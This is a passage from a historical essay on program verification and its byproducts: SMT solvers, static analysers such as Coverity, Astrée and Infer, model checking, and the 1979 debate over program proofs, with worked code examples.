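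Research on automated planning suggests that people outside verification might have reached the central idea around 1999. That year, Steven Wolfman and Daniel Weld of the University of Washington presented LPSAT, which connected a SAT solver to a program for linear arithmetic so that a planner could account for resources such as fuel. Alessandro Armando and colleagues did something similar for constraints on time. Their creators wanted plans rather than proofs, but these programs have the basic design of a modern SMT solver. The programs can't count as fully independent, because Nelson and Oppen's work had been in print for twenty years. Still, joining a SAT solver to one arithmetic procedure doesn't require a general method for making several procedures cooperate, and better SAT solvers had made the step attractive.

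Users gained less than the twenty years between 1979 and 1999, because few people outside research groups could do much with combined procedures until SAT solvers became fast. By the time Chaff appeared, the verification programme had produced a tested method for handling functions, arrays and arithmetic, and people who knew how to build such systems. Without that work, planners would probably have added arrays and unknown functions slowly, since they had little use for them. A reasonable guess is that solvers as general as Z3 came three to ten years earlier than they otherwise would have.

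The value of those years depends on how the solver is used. For SAGE and the driver checker, Z3's advantage over a good translation to SAT may be small. For program proofs it is large, but far fewer people write them. Part of Z3's value also comes from the SAT search inside it. Chip testers and two undergraduates did most to make that search fast, so that part should not be credited to the verification programme.

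## Static analysers

Many tools that warn programmers about errors use no logic solver, or use one for only part of the job. Two groups built them. Compiler writers analysed programs to make them run faster, and other engineers found that similar methods could expose bugs. Theorists wanted to prove things about every run of a program, and a few of them built analysers that can certify that a program contains no errors of a given class.

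### Bug finders from compilers and operating systems

Gary Kildall published a general method for analysing programs in 1973, and his purpose was optimisation. One of its uses is to find values that the compiler can work out in advance:

```
x = 3;
if (p) y = x + 1;
else   y = 4;
z = 2 * y;
```

The analysis records what must be true after each line. Both branches set y to 4, so y is 4 where they meet, and the compiler can replace the last line with z = 8. If the second branch had set y to 5, the analysis would record only that y may vary. For a loop, the analysis goes through the loop repeatedly until the records stop changing. Compiler writers call this data-flow analysis. Its records have to be correct for every run, since a compiler that treats a changing variable as a constant will break a working program.

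Records of this kind can also show that a program may read a variable before giving it a value. Early bug finders were cruder. Stephen Johnson of Bell Labs wrote lint, which he described in a 1978 report, because the C compilers of the day compiled quickly but did little checking. To find such variables, lint reported any local variable whose first use appeared in the file before its first assignment. This rule ignores the order in which the lines run, so lint could flag a correct program and miss a real error.

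PREfix, from a company that Microsoft bought in 1999, simulated C and C++ programs along a limited number of paths through each function. It summarised each function for use wherever other code called it. FindBugs, which David Hovemeyer and William Pugh developed at the University of Maryland, searched Java programs for known kinds of mistake. Pugh later spent a sabbatical applying it to Google's code. According to Haldar's summary, *Bug finding and static analysis in the real world*, FindBugs found many bugs there, but very few were serious or had caused trouble in production. Code review and tests had already caught most of the serious ones.

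Dawson Engler's group at Stanford had a background in operating systems. Slides by Chou, Chelf and colleagues, *A couple billion lines of code later*, list his doctoral thesis on a new operating system and sum up the group's outlook as "Main religion = results." The group looked for simple rules that programs have to obey, such as releasing every lock they acquire. (A lock stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once.) Their checker followed the paths through the code after a lock was acquired and reported any that didn't release it. Bessey and colleagues (2010) recall in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* that they would run a set of checks over a few million lines, typically Linux, count the bugs and write a paper.

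They began selling the tool in 2002 under the name Coverity. It was not designed to show that errors were absent, and it skipped code that was too hard to analyse, sometimes whole files. Around 2000 this approach was controversial among researchers, many of whom preferred sound tools.

### Whether abstract interpretation began with proof

The theorists' line of static analysers starts in Grenoble with Radhia and Patrick Cousot's theory of abstract interpretation, which describes how to run a program on approximate descriptions of its data instead of the data themselves. A simple case is sign analysis, which records only whether each number is positive, negative or zero.

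*A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2024) traces abstract interpretation to program proof. In the summer of 1973, Radhia Cousot attended a school in Marktoberdorf, where Edsger Dijkstra proved programs correct by inventing invariants. She thought of calculating them instead. To keep the calculation feasible, she started with intervals, such as "i lies between 0 and 9", which she knew from numerical analysis and operational research. She and Patrick Cousot worked in isolation until a reviewer of their research contract brought them Kildall's thesis and a paper on compilers by Frances Allen. At first they thought others had invented everything before them.

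Compilers feature more prominently in a paper from the time than in Patrick Cousot's recollection half a century later. *Static Verification of Dynamic Type Properties of Variables* (Cousot and Cousot, 1975) starts from a compiler writer's problem. A Pascal compiler cannot tell whether every array index will lie within its bounds, so it adds checks to the finished program. The paper's algorithm would carry out most of these checks during compilation. The paper lists uses that improve efficiency, such as removing redundant tests and choosing data structures, as well as verifying that the program uses operations correctly.

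Both Cousots had also worked on compilers before. Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2021), in *History of Abstract Interpretation*, report that each wrote about parsing, the first stage of compilation, in 1972, and that Patrick then studied ways to optimise definitions of programming languages. The Cousots seem to have started from both proof and compilers, since the idea of computing invariants came from proof and the first published use for it came from compilers.

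Citations are a poor guide to influence here. The Cousots' 1976 paper cites Peter Naur, who in the 1960s had checked Algol programs by going through them as if running them, with types in place of values. Naur chaired their session and thanked them for building so beautifully on his work. Patrick Cousot admits that they had discovered Naur's work only after doing their own and did not dare tell him.

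Naur's method shows that compiler writers already had the idea of running a program on descriptions. They also came close to interval analysis. In 1977 William Harrison of IBM published a method for finding the ranges of variables, again for compilers. The Cousots added a general way to make such an analysis stop, called widening, and a proof that its results hold for every run. Early data-flow analysis had no explicit link to what a program means, as Giacobazzi and Ranzato point out, so nobody could prove in general that an analysis was right. The Cousots found mistakes in their predecessors' work, including a wrong rule of signs in a paper by Michel Sintzoff.

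Cousot and Cousot (1977) then showed in *Abstract interpretation* that Kildall's algorithm and several others were cases of one theory. Compiler researchers were generalising data-flow analysis at the same time, but their framework covered only analyses that are certain to finish within a known number of steps. It did not cover interval analysis, because an interval can grow forever.

### One loop, two kinds of checker

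The following loop adds up elements of an array:

```
int a[10];
...
i = 0;
while (i < 10) {
    sum = sum + a[i + 1];
    i = i + 1;
}
```

The ten elements are numbered 0 to 9. On the last pass i is 9, so the program tries to read element 10, which doesn't exist. In C, the program will usually read whatever is next in memory and continue.

An interval analysis keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for i. The table shows these bounds where the program tests whether i < 10, inside the loop before i increases, and in the index i + 1.

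| Stage of the analysis | i at the test | i inside the loop | i + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On entry | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [1, 1] |
| After one pass | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [1, 2] |
| After widening | [0, ∞] | [0, 9] | [1, 10] |
| After one more pass | [0, 10] | [0, 9] | [1, 10] |

After one pass, i may be 0, its value on entry, or 1, its value after the increment. Further passes would give [0, 2], then [0, 3], and so on, so a loop that runs a billion times would take a billion steps to analyse. Widening avoids this by moving the rising upper bound straight to infinity. This overestimates the range but is safe, and the test i < 10 limits the value inside the loop to at most 9. The increment then gives [1, 10], and joining that with the initial 0 gives [0, 10] at the test. Another pass changes nothing, so the analysis stops.

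The index lies in [1, 10] and the array's valid indices are [0, 9], so the analyser warns that the program may read past the end. If the programmer changes the test to i < 9, the index lies in [1, 9] and the warning disappears. The absence of a warning then proves that every pass through the loop stays within the array.

The analyser has also found a loop invariant, 0 ≤ i ≤ 10, without help. In Hoare's division program, a person had to supply the invariant, x = r + y × q. The method can be automated because it proves much less. For example, intervals cannot express Hoare's invariant, because it relates four variables.

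A pattern-based checker looks for suspicious patterns in the program's text. The usual mistake in such loops is to write i <= 10, but a rule against that would find nothing here, because this loop uses i < 10, which is normally the right test for an array of ten. A rule against a[i + 1] inside a loop with that test would catch the error instantly, with a message any programmer understands, but would miss the same error if the program first stored i + 1 in another variable or passed it to a function. A tool that simulates paths through the program, but follows only the first two or three passes of the loop, would also miss the error, because those passes read elements that exist.

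Intervals can also cause false alarms. Suppose the original loop increases i by 2 each time. Then i takes the values 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, the highest index is 9, and the program is correct. The interval inside the loop is still [0, 9], so the analyser gives the same warning. It can avoid this by also recording whether i is odd or even, because an even number in [0, 9] is at most 8, so the index is at most 9. Sound analysers reduce false alarms mainly by combining simple descriptions in this way, and each addition takes specialist work.

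### What Coverity's customers accepted

Coverity's experience shows what ordinary companies wanted from an analyser. By December 2009, about 700 customers had licensed Coverity's analyser for more than a billion lines of code. Bessey and colleagues base their account largely on sales trials, in which an engineer typically ran the tool on a company's code in the morning and presented the warnings to its programmers in the afternoon. They were selling the product, and their account includes no controlled comparisons, though much of it concerns their own failures.

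Once false alarms exceeded about 30 percent, customers tended to ignore the tool. They then dismissed complicated true warnings as false, which lowered their trust further. Coverity aimed for less than 20 percent in its established checks, and usually chose to miss bugs rather than raise more false alarms.

Customers also rejected true warnings that they couldn't follow. For many years Coverity gave up checking for races, in which two parts of a program use the same data at once in an unpredictable order. Finding races was not too difficult, but explaining them to users was. Some simple errors met resistance as well. One programmer defended code that wrote one element past the end of an array, insisting that the C standard permitted it, and ended a heated argument by agreeing to disagree. (The standard lets a program compute the address just past the end but not write there.)

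Customers did not always welcome improvements to an analyser. At one company, version 2.4 of Coverity's tool found about 2,400 errors, and programmers fixed half of them over time. Version 3.6 then reported 3,600. The manager was furious that the upgrade had wiped out his staff's progress and that the old version had missed so many errors. Coverity afterwards tried to keep changes in its results below 5 percent per release, which ruled out many analysis techniques. Companies with more than about 1,000 warnings often left the old ones alone and fixed only new ones, because changing code that had worked for years might break it.

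A sound analyser would have done badly in these trials, because it cannot drop a warning that is hard to explain or skip a file whose code is strange. Hoare argued in 2009 that basing an analysis on mathematical proof is much cheaper than dealing with false alarms one by one. Coverity instead kept false alarms down by giving up proof, which was cheaper for most of its customers.

### Polyspace, Astrée and Airbus

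On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself after an arithmetic overflow, in which a number is too large for the space the program has reserved for it. Hoare says that managers responded with more testing, and Monniaux (2019) reports that researchers at INRIA, the French computer science institute, were also commissioned to design an analyser for such bugs. Alain Deutsch, who developed it, began selling it in 1999 as Polyspace. According to a page of the European Daedalus project, the errors it detected in C and Ada programs included array indexes out of bounds, division by zero, overflow and variables without a value.

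There had been little interest until then. Four weeks before the explosion, a reader of a discussion group for compiler writers had asked whether any compiler could detect that all of a program's array references were safe. Cousot (1996) replied by citing his papers from 1976 and 1977. The theory had been in print for twenty years before the explosion created a customer for it. Deutsch then brought a product to market in less than three years.

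Airbus tried Polyspace and found that it gave too many false alarms. After an industry seminar in Paris in January 1999, an Airbus engineer approached Radhia Cousot, and the talks that followed led to the Daedalus project. According to Cousot, the company behind Polyspace was reluctant to adopt the group's proposals, so eight researchers voted unanimously in a secret ballot to build a small prototype of their own, which grew into Astrée.

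Flight software was becoming too large for people to check warnings by hand. Cousot (2007) put the code of one flight-control computer at 130,000 lines in the first version for the A340 and a million for the A380. The Astrée team kept the analysis sound and removed false alarms by adding descriptions suited to this kind of program, such as ones for the digital filters that smooth sensor readings. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (2003) reported that such refinements had cut the false alarms on one flight-control program from about 1,200 to 11. By Cousot's account, Astrée later proved the A380's control code free of run-time errors before the aircraft first flew in 2005.

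The result covers a narrow class of programs and properties. At first Astrée did not accept programs that used recursion or requested memory while running, features that flight software avoids. Software free of run-time errors can also still fly the aircraft incorrectly. The figures come from the tool's creators. Some outside evidence comes from a 2020 evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute, in which Astrée was one of only two analysers to satisfy criteria that include soundness. Cousot now says that Astrée has thousands of licensed users and can analyse more than ten million lines in an hour.

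### Separation logic and Infer

Infer, an analyser that Facebook uses on its mobile apps and other code, descends most directly from Hoare's proof rules. Hoare had expected in 1969 that pointers would cause trouble. Suppose, for example, that the memory at address y contains 2 and the program stores 5 at address x. The memory at y still contains 2 only if x and y are different addresses. With 50 pointers, a proof may have to show that the two addresses differ in each of 1,225 pairs.

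John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others solved this around 2000 with separation logic. It adds a symbol that means "and, in a separate part of memory":

```
x ↦ 1  *  y ↦ 2
```

The formula says that x and y lead to different places, containing 1 and 2. Storing 5 at x changes one part and leaves the other alone, so the result is x ↦ 5 * y ↦ 2. The general rule, in Hoare's notation with C for the program, is:

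```
if P {C} Q, then (P * R) {C} (Q * R)
```

Here R describes memory that C does not use, and a side condition stops C from changing variables that appear in R. An analyser can therefore examine a function once, considering only the memory it uses, and reuse the result wherever other code calls that function. In 2009 O'Hearn, Cristiano Calcagno, Dino Distefano and Hongseok Yang published a way to work out automatically what memory a function needs. Several of them turned it into a product at the start-up Monoidics, which Facebook bought in 2013.

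Facebook's experience with Infer is unusually good evidence about how programmers respond to warnings. As Distefano and three colleagues report in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019), they first ran Infer on the existing code and gave programmers lists of the errors it found. Programmers fixed almost none of them, even though the team believed that fewer than 20 percent of the warnings were false. When the team instead ran the same analysis on each change as a programmer submitted it for review, programmers fixed over 70 percent of the reported errors.

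This was a before-and-after comparison at one company, by the team that built the tool. The two sets of warnings also differed, because a review covers code that its author has just written and still remembers. But small differences in accuracy can't explain so large a change. The change is consistent with how Coverity's customers fixed new bugs and left old ones alone. It also suggests that a target of 20 percent false alarms is not enough if the warning reaches a programmer who has moved on to other work.

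The theory helped here because it let Infer analyse functions separately, and so check a small change to a huge program in minutes. But PREfix had reused summaries of functions in the 1990s without separation logic, so the theory was not the only way to do this. Infer's purpose at Facebook was also closer to Coverity's than to Astrée's. Programmers used it to find errors, and a change that raised no warning could still contain one.

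### Whether hackers created the demand

Hoare credited hackers with getting the software industry interested in verification. He wrote that they cost an estimated $4 billion each time they shut down commercial activity worldwide, and that nobody had predicted it. Many of the attacks were worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. Code Red in 2001 and Slammer in 2003 both entered through Microsoft software that wrote past the end of a block of memory. In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's employees to put security ahead of new features, and the company then paused work on Windows to search the code for weaknesses.

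The tools came before most of this:

| Year | Tools | Events that raised demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | | The Morris worm, partly through an array overflow |
| 1996 | | Ariane 5 |
| 1999 | Polyspace on sale; Microsoft buys PREfix | |
| 2000 | First papers from Engler's group | |
| 2001 | | Code Red |
| 2002 | Coverity on sale | Gates's memo |
| 2003 | Astrée team reports on flight-control code | Slammer |

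Microsoft thus owned a serious bug finder more than two years before the memo. A commenter signing as Matthias made a similar point on a blog post by Regehr (2012). He recalled that when Gates called for static analysis after a series of software disasters, the tools had already been in development for a decade. According to Matthias, one of the researchers, Daniel Weise, moved to product development and found that he could replace the elaborate tool with much simpler checks, such as those on array bounds and the release of memory. This is one commenter's memory, but it fits the dates.

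If Matthias is right, the security drive benefited from earlier work on elaborate tools, which had given Microsoft experienced people and shown that automatic checking could work on Windows. The simple checks it also used needed little theory, and a company with Microsoft's resources could probably have written them within a year or two of wanting them. Attacks also prompted much of the spending on wider use. Coverity, which funded itself from revenue until 2007, had more than 1,100 customers by mid-2011, according to Chou (2011).

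Demand alone had not been enough before. The Morris worm exploited an array overflow in 1988, when few businesses depended on the internet, and no comparable market for analysers followed. Microsoft's SAGE found many such weaknesses by running programs on inputs chosen by a solver, contrary to Hoare's claim that only analysis of program text could find them. In 2012 Regehr doubted that static analysis had yet had a major effect on the quality of Microsoft's software, since testing still caught most of the bugs that mattered and the company still issued patches constantly.

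### What engineers would have built anyway

Without a tradition of proving programs correct, programmers would almost certainly still have lightweight bug finders, and these tools would probably have arrived at about the same time. Lint was a response to the shortcomings of C compilers. Engler's group had a background in operating systems and treated its checks as an extension of the compiler. Their customers wanted things that proofs do not provide, such as short explanations and few surprises.

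Analysers that certify the absence of a class of errors are harder to imagine without that tradition. Compiler writers cared about soundness, because a wrong optimisation breaks a program, but they had little reason to pursue precision. If a compiler can't show that an index is safe, it leaves the check in, and the program runs very slightly slower. Certifying a program requires settling every case, which is much more work, and until the 1990s hardly anyone outside verification research wanted such certification.

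Airbus and the builders of Ariane did eventually want sound analysis, and run-time checks were no substitute. On Ariane 5 the processor detected the overflow, but the navigation computer responded by shutting down. Without the earlier work on proof, engineers starting in 1996 would have had range analysis from compilers, much faster machines and a specific need, but not widening, the proofs of soundness or the methods for combining descriptions, which had taken the Cousots about six years to develop. A reasonable guess is that work on proof brought sound analysers for large programs five to ten years earlier. Some of the credit belongs to compiler research, where the Cousots first used the idea.

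## Whether aiming at proof delayed useful tools

The least favourable view of program verification is that engineers would have had the same tools sooner without it. On this view, researchers came to judge each other's work by the standard of full correctness and saw a tool that found half the errors in a program as a failed proof, so able people spent years proving small programs correct when they could have been improving tests and bug finders. That loss would count as displacement in the net-value formula.

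Showing that the pursuit of proof delayed a useful tool requires a case in which somebody already had the idea, the computers of the time could have run the tool, and researchers passed it over because it fell short of proof. A tool's late arrival is not enough, because most tools are delayed by something.

### Testing and assertions

The founders of program verification had a low opinion of testing. McCarthy wrote in 1962 that programmers should stop debugging and write proofs for a computer to check. Hoare expected testing to become less effective as programs grew. In 2009 he admitted that he had got this "spectacularly wrong", and called it his "basic mistake" to have set proof against testing. He had not realised that tests work largely through their effect on programmers. People concentrate harder when they know that a test will expose any slip, and those who make many errors tend to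 leave the profession. A count of failures also helps programmers resist a manager who wants to deliver too early.

When Hoare joined Microsoft after retiring from university in 1999, he was surprised to find its programmers using assertions, conditions in a program's text that should hold whenever the program reaches them. In his own method, assertions tell a prover what to prove. At Microsoft, the computer evaluated them during overnight tests, and programmers removed the more expensive ones before delivery. The division program shows how this helps. Suppose somebody has typed 2 + q instead of 1 + q in the loop:

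```
r := r − y
q := 2 + q
assert x = r + y × q
```

With x = 17 and y = 5, an ordinary test runs to the end and gives a quotient of 6, and the programmer has to work out where it went wrong. With the assertion, the program stops on the first pass, when r is 12 and q is 2, because 12 + 5 × 2 is 22, not 17. The assertion is the invariant from Hoare's proof, but the computer checks it for only one pair of numbers.

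Assertions are older than Hoare's rules. In 1947 Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann put "assertion boxes" in their flow diagrams to record what had to be true at certain points. In 1949 Turing proposed that a programmer should supply assertions that somebody else could check one by one, and from which the correctness of the whole program would follow. All three wanted people to be able to reason about programs, so testers got the idea from that tradition. The 1979 Unix manual still described C's assert, which stops a program when a condition is false, as "program verification".

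There is no sign that aiming at proof delayed assertions or testing tools. Programmers at Bell Labs and Microsoft ran assertions despite Hoare's neglect of testing, and research on testing continued through the 1970s, partly by people from verification. In 1976 Jim King, who had proposed the verifying compiler, described a testing system that ran programs on symbols instead of numbers and recorded the conditions for taking each path. Microsoft's SAGE uses the same idea but came some thirty years later, mainly because the method needs fast solvers.

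### A lock for two processes

Model checking is a harder case, because its inventors knew program proof well and had become frustrated with it. A model checker explores all reachable states of a system to test whether a property holds. The method suits concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once and errors depend on timing.

Suppose processes A and B share some data that only one of them may use at a time. A variable called lock is supposed to be 1 while the data are in use, and each process keeps repeating three lines:

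```
1: wait until lock = 0
2: lock := 1
3: use the data, then set lock := 0
```

A state consists of the line each process has reached and the value of lock. At the start, both processes are at line 1 and lock is 0. In most states either process could move next, so the checker follows both possibilities, and it continues until it finds no new states. It is looking for a state in which both processes are at line 3, and finds one after four steps:

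| Event | A | B | lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A sees that the lock is free | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B sees that the lock is free | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A sets the lock | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B sets the lock | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The checker prints this sequence as a counterexample. An ordinary test would reveal the error only if the computer happened to switch processes between lines 1 and 2, and the failure might not recur when the programmer looked for it.

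The fix is to merge lines 1 and 2 into a single step that the other process cannot interrupt. Most processors have an instruction for this. Only three states are then reachable: both processes are waiting, A is using the data, or B is. The checker has now proved, without anyone having to write a proof, that the two processes never use the data at the same time.

Users usually state such properties in temporal logic, which describes the order of events. G means "at every moment from now on", and F means "now or at some later moment":

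```
G not (A at 3 and B at 3)
G (B at 1 implies F (B at 3))
```

The second formula means that B never waits forever. The repaired lock does not guarantee this, because A could release and retake the lock endlessly. A checker reports the loop, and the designer can change the lock or add the assumption that a process which repeatedly gets the chance to proceed will eventually do so.

The method's weakness is that the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of processes. A network of 100 cash machines, each with ten states, can have 10^100 states.

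### From hand proofs to model checking

Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, who named model checking in 1981, both described its origin in Grumberg and Veith's *25 Years of Model Checking* (2008). Clarke had written his doctoral thesis on Hoare's logic. Most formal research on concurrent programs at the time consisted of proofs by hand, and he was "quite skeptical" that these would work for larger programs. Emerson also objected that failing to find a proof doesn't show whether the program is wrong or the person wasn't clever enough. Since most programs contain errors, he thought a method that could not identify them had a serious drawback.

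In January 1981 Clarke heard a talk on temporal logic and struggled to understand the more complicated formulas. He spent hours drawing small state diagrams and working out which formulas were true of them. His first guess was often wrong, so he looked for an algorithm to do it. He then realized that engineers already specified complex communication protocols as state machines, which such an algorithm could check. Emerson, his doctoral student, saw how to make it work for the whole logic. Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis independently developed a similar method in France at about the same time.

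The inventors of model checking also owed a good deal to the ambition, although these recollections make their method look like a product of its failure. According to the University of Texas' *Brief Biography* of Emerson, a paper in which Hoare proved a program called Find correct helped draw Emerson to the subject. In 1977, Amir Pnueli had proposed temporal logic as a way to prove properties of concurrent programs by hand. Clarke and Emerson kept the aim of checking every possible run and gave up only the idea that a person should construct the proof.

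Engineers had already worked out the other half of the method. In 1978 Gregor Bochmann published a way to check communication protocols by systematically exploring their states, and Colin West had automated much the same thing. A checker that Gerard Holzmann wrote at AT&T found its first real bug in telephone switching software on 21 November 1980, before Clarke and Emerson's paper appeared. Bochmann later told Clarke that model checking had added nothing new to state exploration, though temporal logic was a more elegant way to say that something must eventually happen. Clarke disagreed that it had added nothing new, because a lot of later research went into representing large sets of states efficiently. Without verification research, engineers would still have had state-exploring checkers for protocols at about the same time, but those checkers would probably have lacked a general language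 for properties for some years.

The history of model checking also contains the best evidence of a delay. Clarke writes that verification researchers largely ignored the work of Bochmann and others on protocols. He has also said that theoreticians found model checking trivial and system builders found it too theoretical, but that formal-methods researchers were even less receptive. In the 1980s, formal-methods researchers usually verified tricky programs of fewer than fifty lines with pen and paper, and might have been insulted if asked how such a program ran on a real computer.

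Clarke had come close to the idea in 1976. A result in his thesis gave a mechanical way to decide whether a program with finitely many states meets its specification. He noticed this at the time, thought it would not be practical, and did not pursue it.

He was probably right about the computers of 1976. He doubts that even the first algorithm of 1981 could have handled a thousand states. His improved checker of the early 1980s could handle up to 100,000 states at about 100 a second, so a large model took about a quarter of an hour. Holzmann recalls that things changed towards the end of the decade with faster machines and more memory, which is when he added temporal properties to his own tool. Around 1990, symbolic model checking, which represents huge sets of states in compact diagrams, made it possible to check some circuits with more than 10^30 states.

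The preference for hand proofs may therefore have delayed the idea by up to five years, if we count from Clarke's thesis. It can't have delayed industrial use by nearly as long, because the checkers could handle only small designs until about 1990.

### Intel's division bug

Clarke's student Bud Mishra was the first to use model checking on hardware, and found an error in a circuit from a well-known textbook on chip design. Chip makers had more reason than most software companies to pay for such a tool, because they can't fix a finished chip by sending customers a new file.

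In 1994, Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. Some entries were missing from a table in the chip, so it calculated 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show that they needed accurate division. After a public outcry, it offered them to everyone and took a $475 million charge.

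Intel was already using formal methods before the bug, which increased demand for them and is a popular explanation for the industry's interest. Limor Fix's chapter in Grumberg and Veith's book, which is based on a 2006 symposium, is titled *Fifteen Years of Formal Property Verification in Intel*, which puts the start at about 1991.

Division was not easy for model checkers either. They represented sets of states with diagrams that grow exponentially when a circuit multiplies, and checking a division involves multiplication. For much of its later work on arithmetic, Intel used HOL Light, a proof assistant that descends from LCF. Chip makers thus needed proof assistants, which had mechanised hand proofs, as well as model checkers, which had replaced them.

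### The norm of soundness

The charge that partial tools looked unworthy fits static analysis best, because many researchers around 2000 objected to unsound tools such as Coverity's. Daniel Jackson and Jeannette Wing had already argued against this attitude in their 1996 article *Lightweight Formal Methods*. They wrote that insisting on complete formalisation made the methods too expensive, and recommended being partial on purpose. A team would describe only the risky part of a system and analyse it with a tool that is good at finding errors, even if it can't prove their absence. Most specifications contain errors, so finding errors is usually worth more than finding proofs. Jackson's tool Alloy works this way, using a SAT solver to check every case up to a small size, such as three users and three files.

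Benjamin Livshits and colleagues described the norm from inside the field in *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015). They reported that practically every realistic analyser for whole programs is unsound by design, because some features of programming languages defeat sound analysis. One of these is JavaScript's eval, which treats a piece of text as program code and runs it:

```
eval(message);
x = items[n];
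```

If the message comes from outside, eval may change n, items or almost anything else. A sound analyser would have to allow for all these changes, so it would produce warnings for most of the program. Designers therefore tend to ignore eval and treat the rest of the language soundly. Livshits and colleagues called such tools "soundy" and asked researchers to state the exceptions, because papers often didn't mention them.

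Their complaint counts against the stronger charge, that the norm kept unsound tools from being built or published, because there would then have been few such papers to complain about. The norm seems to have influenced how researchers described their tools more than what they built. Researchers could also find an audience elsewhere for tools that made no claim to soundness. Engler's group presented its checkers in 2000 at an operating systems conference, where finding bugs in Linux was a good argument for a tool.

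More than twenty years still passed between lint and Engler's papers, and the norm may have discouraged some researchers during that time. But companies didn't need academic approval to build bug finders, and they built few. Smaller machines and weak demand also explain much of the gap, so the norm may have delayed useful tools by a few years, but this is hard to establish.

The norm also had benefits. In the comments on his 2012 post, Regehr asked whether anyone except people who write programming-language papers cares if a type system is sound. Matthias, the commenter who had described Microsoft's early analysis tools, replied that soundness saves programmers time. In C++, a wrong value may come from a faulty operation anywhere in the program, whereas a sound language narrows the search to a small part of it. He recalled an IBM project with 120 software architects that measured three to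 four times the productivity after switching from C++ to Java, and he was willing to credit half of the gain to Java's automatic memory management. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because he was recalling a before-and-after comparison more than a decade later.

### The case against the sceptics

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who wants powerful AI systems to prove that their actions are safe, makes the opposite charge. He blames today's insecure software on supposed experts who, he says, have preferred sloppy design to proof ever since Turing's 1949 paper. He considers a 1979 paper the low point and says it set computer science back by decades.

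*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argues that program proofs can't earn trust the way mathematical proofs do. In mathematics, a published proof does not by itself establish a theorem. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before someone found the flaw. Mathematicians come to trust a result by reading the proof, retelling it in their own words, generalising it and using it elsewhere. On the paper's account, program proofs are long and shallow, so nobody will want to read them and this process can't begin.

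De Millo, Lipton and Perlis did not think that having a machine check the proof would solve the problem. They imagined a programmer who feeds in 300 lines of code and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED", which he can only take on faith. In practice, they expected that any real system would always get the message "NOT VERIFIED".

They also objected that real specifications are long and untidy (the French railways' payroll had more than 3,000 rates of pay), and that no proof can show that a specification captures what people want. Real programs also change constantly, and changing one line can have effects anywhere, so they saw no reason why verifying the new version should be easier than verifying the old one. They recommended aiming for reliability, as other engineers do, since engineers never take "reliable" to mean "perfect".

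The point about specifications has held up best, and Hoare conceded it in 2009. The objection about readers is weaker than it looked because, as LCF already showed, people do not have to read a proof if they trust the small program that checks each step. Changed programs have also been easier to verify again than the sceptics expected, as several teams in the survey by Huang and colleagues found.

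Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach*, wrote that he had mixed feelings about the paper but that its points were still relevant. One reader replied with a test of whether proofs make software more trustworthy. Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, had found errors in every compiler its developers tried. But it found none in the verified middle part of CompCert, and by early 2011 its developers had spent six years of processor time testing the newest version without finding any wrong code. These test results are good evidence that the proof improved the compiler.

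### Whether the 1979 paper held anything back

*The Proof of Correctness Wars*, a column in the journal that published the paper, recalls that hardly any practitioners were paying attention to verification even before the paper appeared. The paper therefore could not have turned many of them away from it. It did attract attention. Edsger Dijkstra called an earlier version "A Political Pamphlet from the Middle Ages", and programmers sent the journal enthusiastic letters.

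Academic publishing had not adopted proof either. Leslie Lamport's comments on his *Letter to the Editor* describe the journal's official 1979 policy for submitting algorithms. The policy set detailed rules for the form of the code and even the comments, but did not ask authors to show that their algorithms were correct. Lamport was appalled, and ironically suggested that the editors had given in to De Millo, Lipton and Perlis. The omission counts against both charges. The critics of verification can hardly say that full correctness dominated computer science if its leading society did not ask for any argument that a published algorithm worked. And if verification had so little influence by 1979, the De Millo, Lipton and Perlis paper could not have done it much damage.

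Research also continued. Nelson and Oppen published their method for combining decision procedures in the same year as the paper, and model checking followed two years later. According to *The Proof of Correctness Wars*, academics kept advocating proof, and the British government came to require formal methods for some military software. Omohundro names no project that the paper stopped, though it may have discouraged some researchers or sponsors who left no record of it. De Millo and colleagues wrote that, even if they were wrong, it was too early to restrict research on programming to any one approach.

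Europe offers a rough comparison because, according to Clarke, interest in verification was always greater there than in the United States. If American scepticism had delayed progress by decades, Europe should have moved far ahead. It has some of the best-known successes, including the Paris metro line, Astrée and CompCert, but most European software has no proof either.

The available machines better explain the slow progress. Lack of memory had hampered Milner's first LCF, and the solvers of 1979 had no conflict-driven learning. By 2009 Hoare thought that faster computers and better algorithms had together taken the field past a "tipping point", where researchers found it easier to use proof tools than to do without them. A friendlier reception in 1979 might have brought in more people to improve the algorithms, but they would still have had too little memory.

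The same limits weaken the charge that the verifiers delayed useful tools. They demanded perfection most strongly when machines were also too small for most of the partial tools, and they softened that demand as machines improved. In 1989 ten defenders of verification protested in *Editorial Process Verification* that one critic, the philosopher James Fetzer, had misrepresented their goal as an absolute guarantee. Another reader of Lipton's post wrote that most researchers had since moved from proving software perfect to finding more bugs at lower cost. He attributed the change partly to mathematical results showing how hard complete verification is, which researchers had obtained by studying the problem.

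## What full-correctness programmes produced when all are counted

Type inference, solvers and sound analysers all exist, so their histories cannot show how many verification programmes left no byproducts. A fair count needs a list made before the outcomes were known. One such list comes from the 1986 *Verification Assessment Study*, in which Richard Kemmerer of the University of California, Santa Barbara, assessed four verification systems for the US government: Affirm, FDM, Gypsy and Enhanced HDM. Each combined a specification language with a theorem prover.

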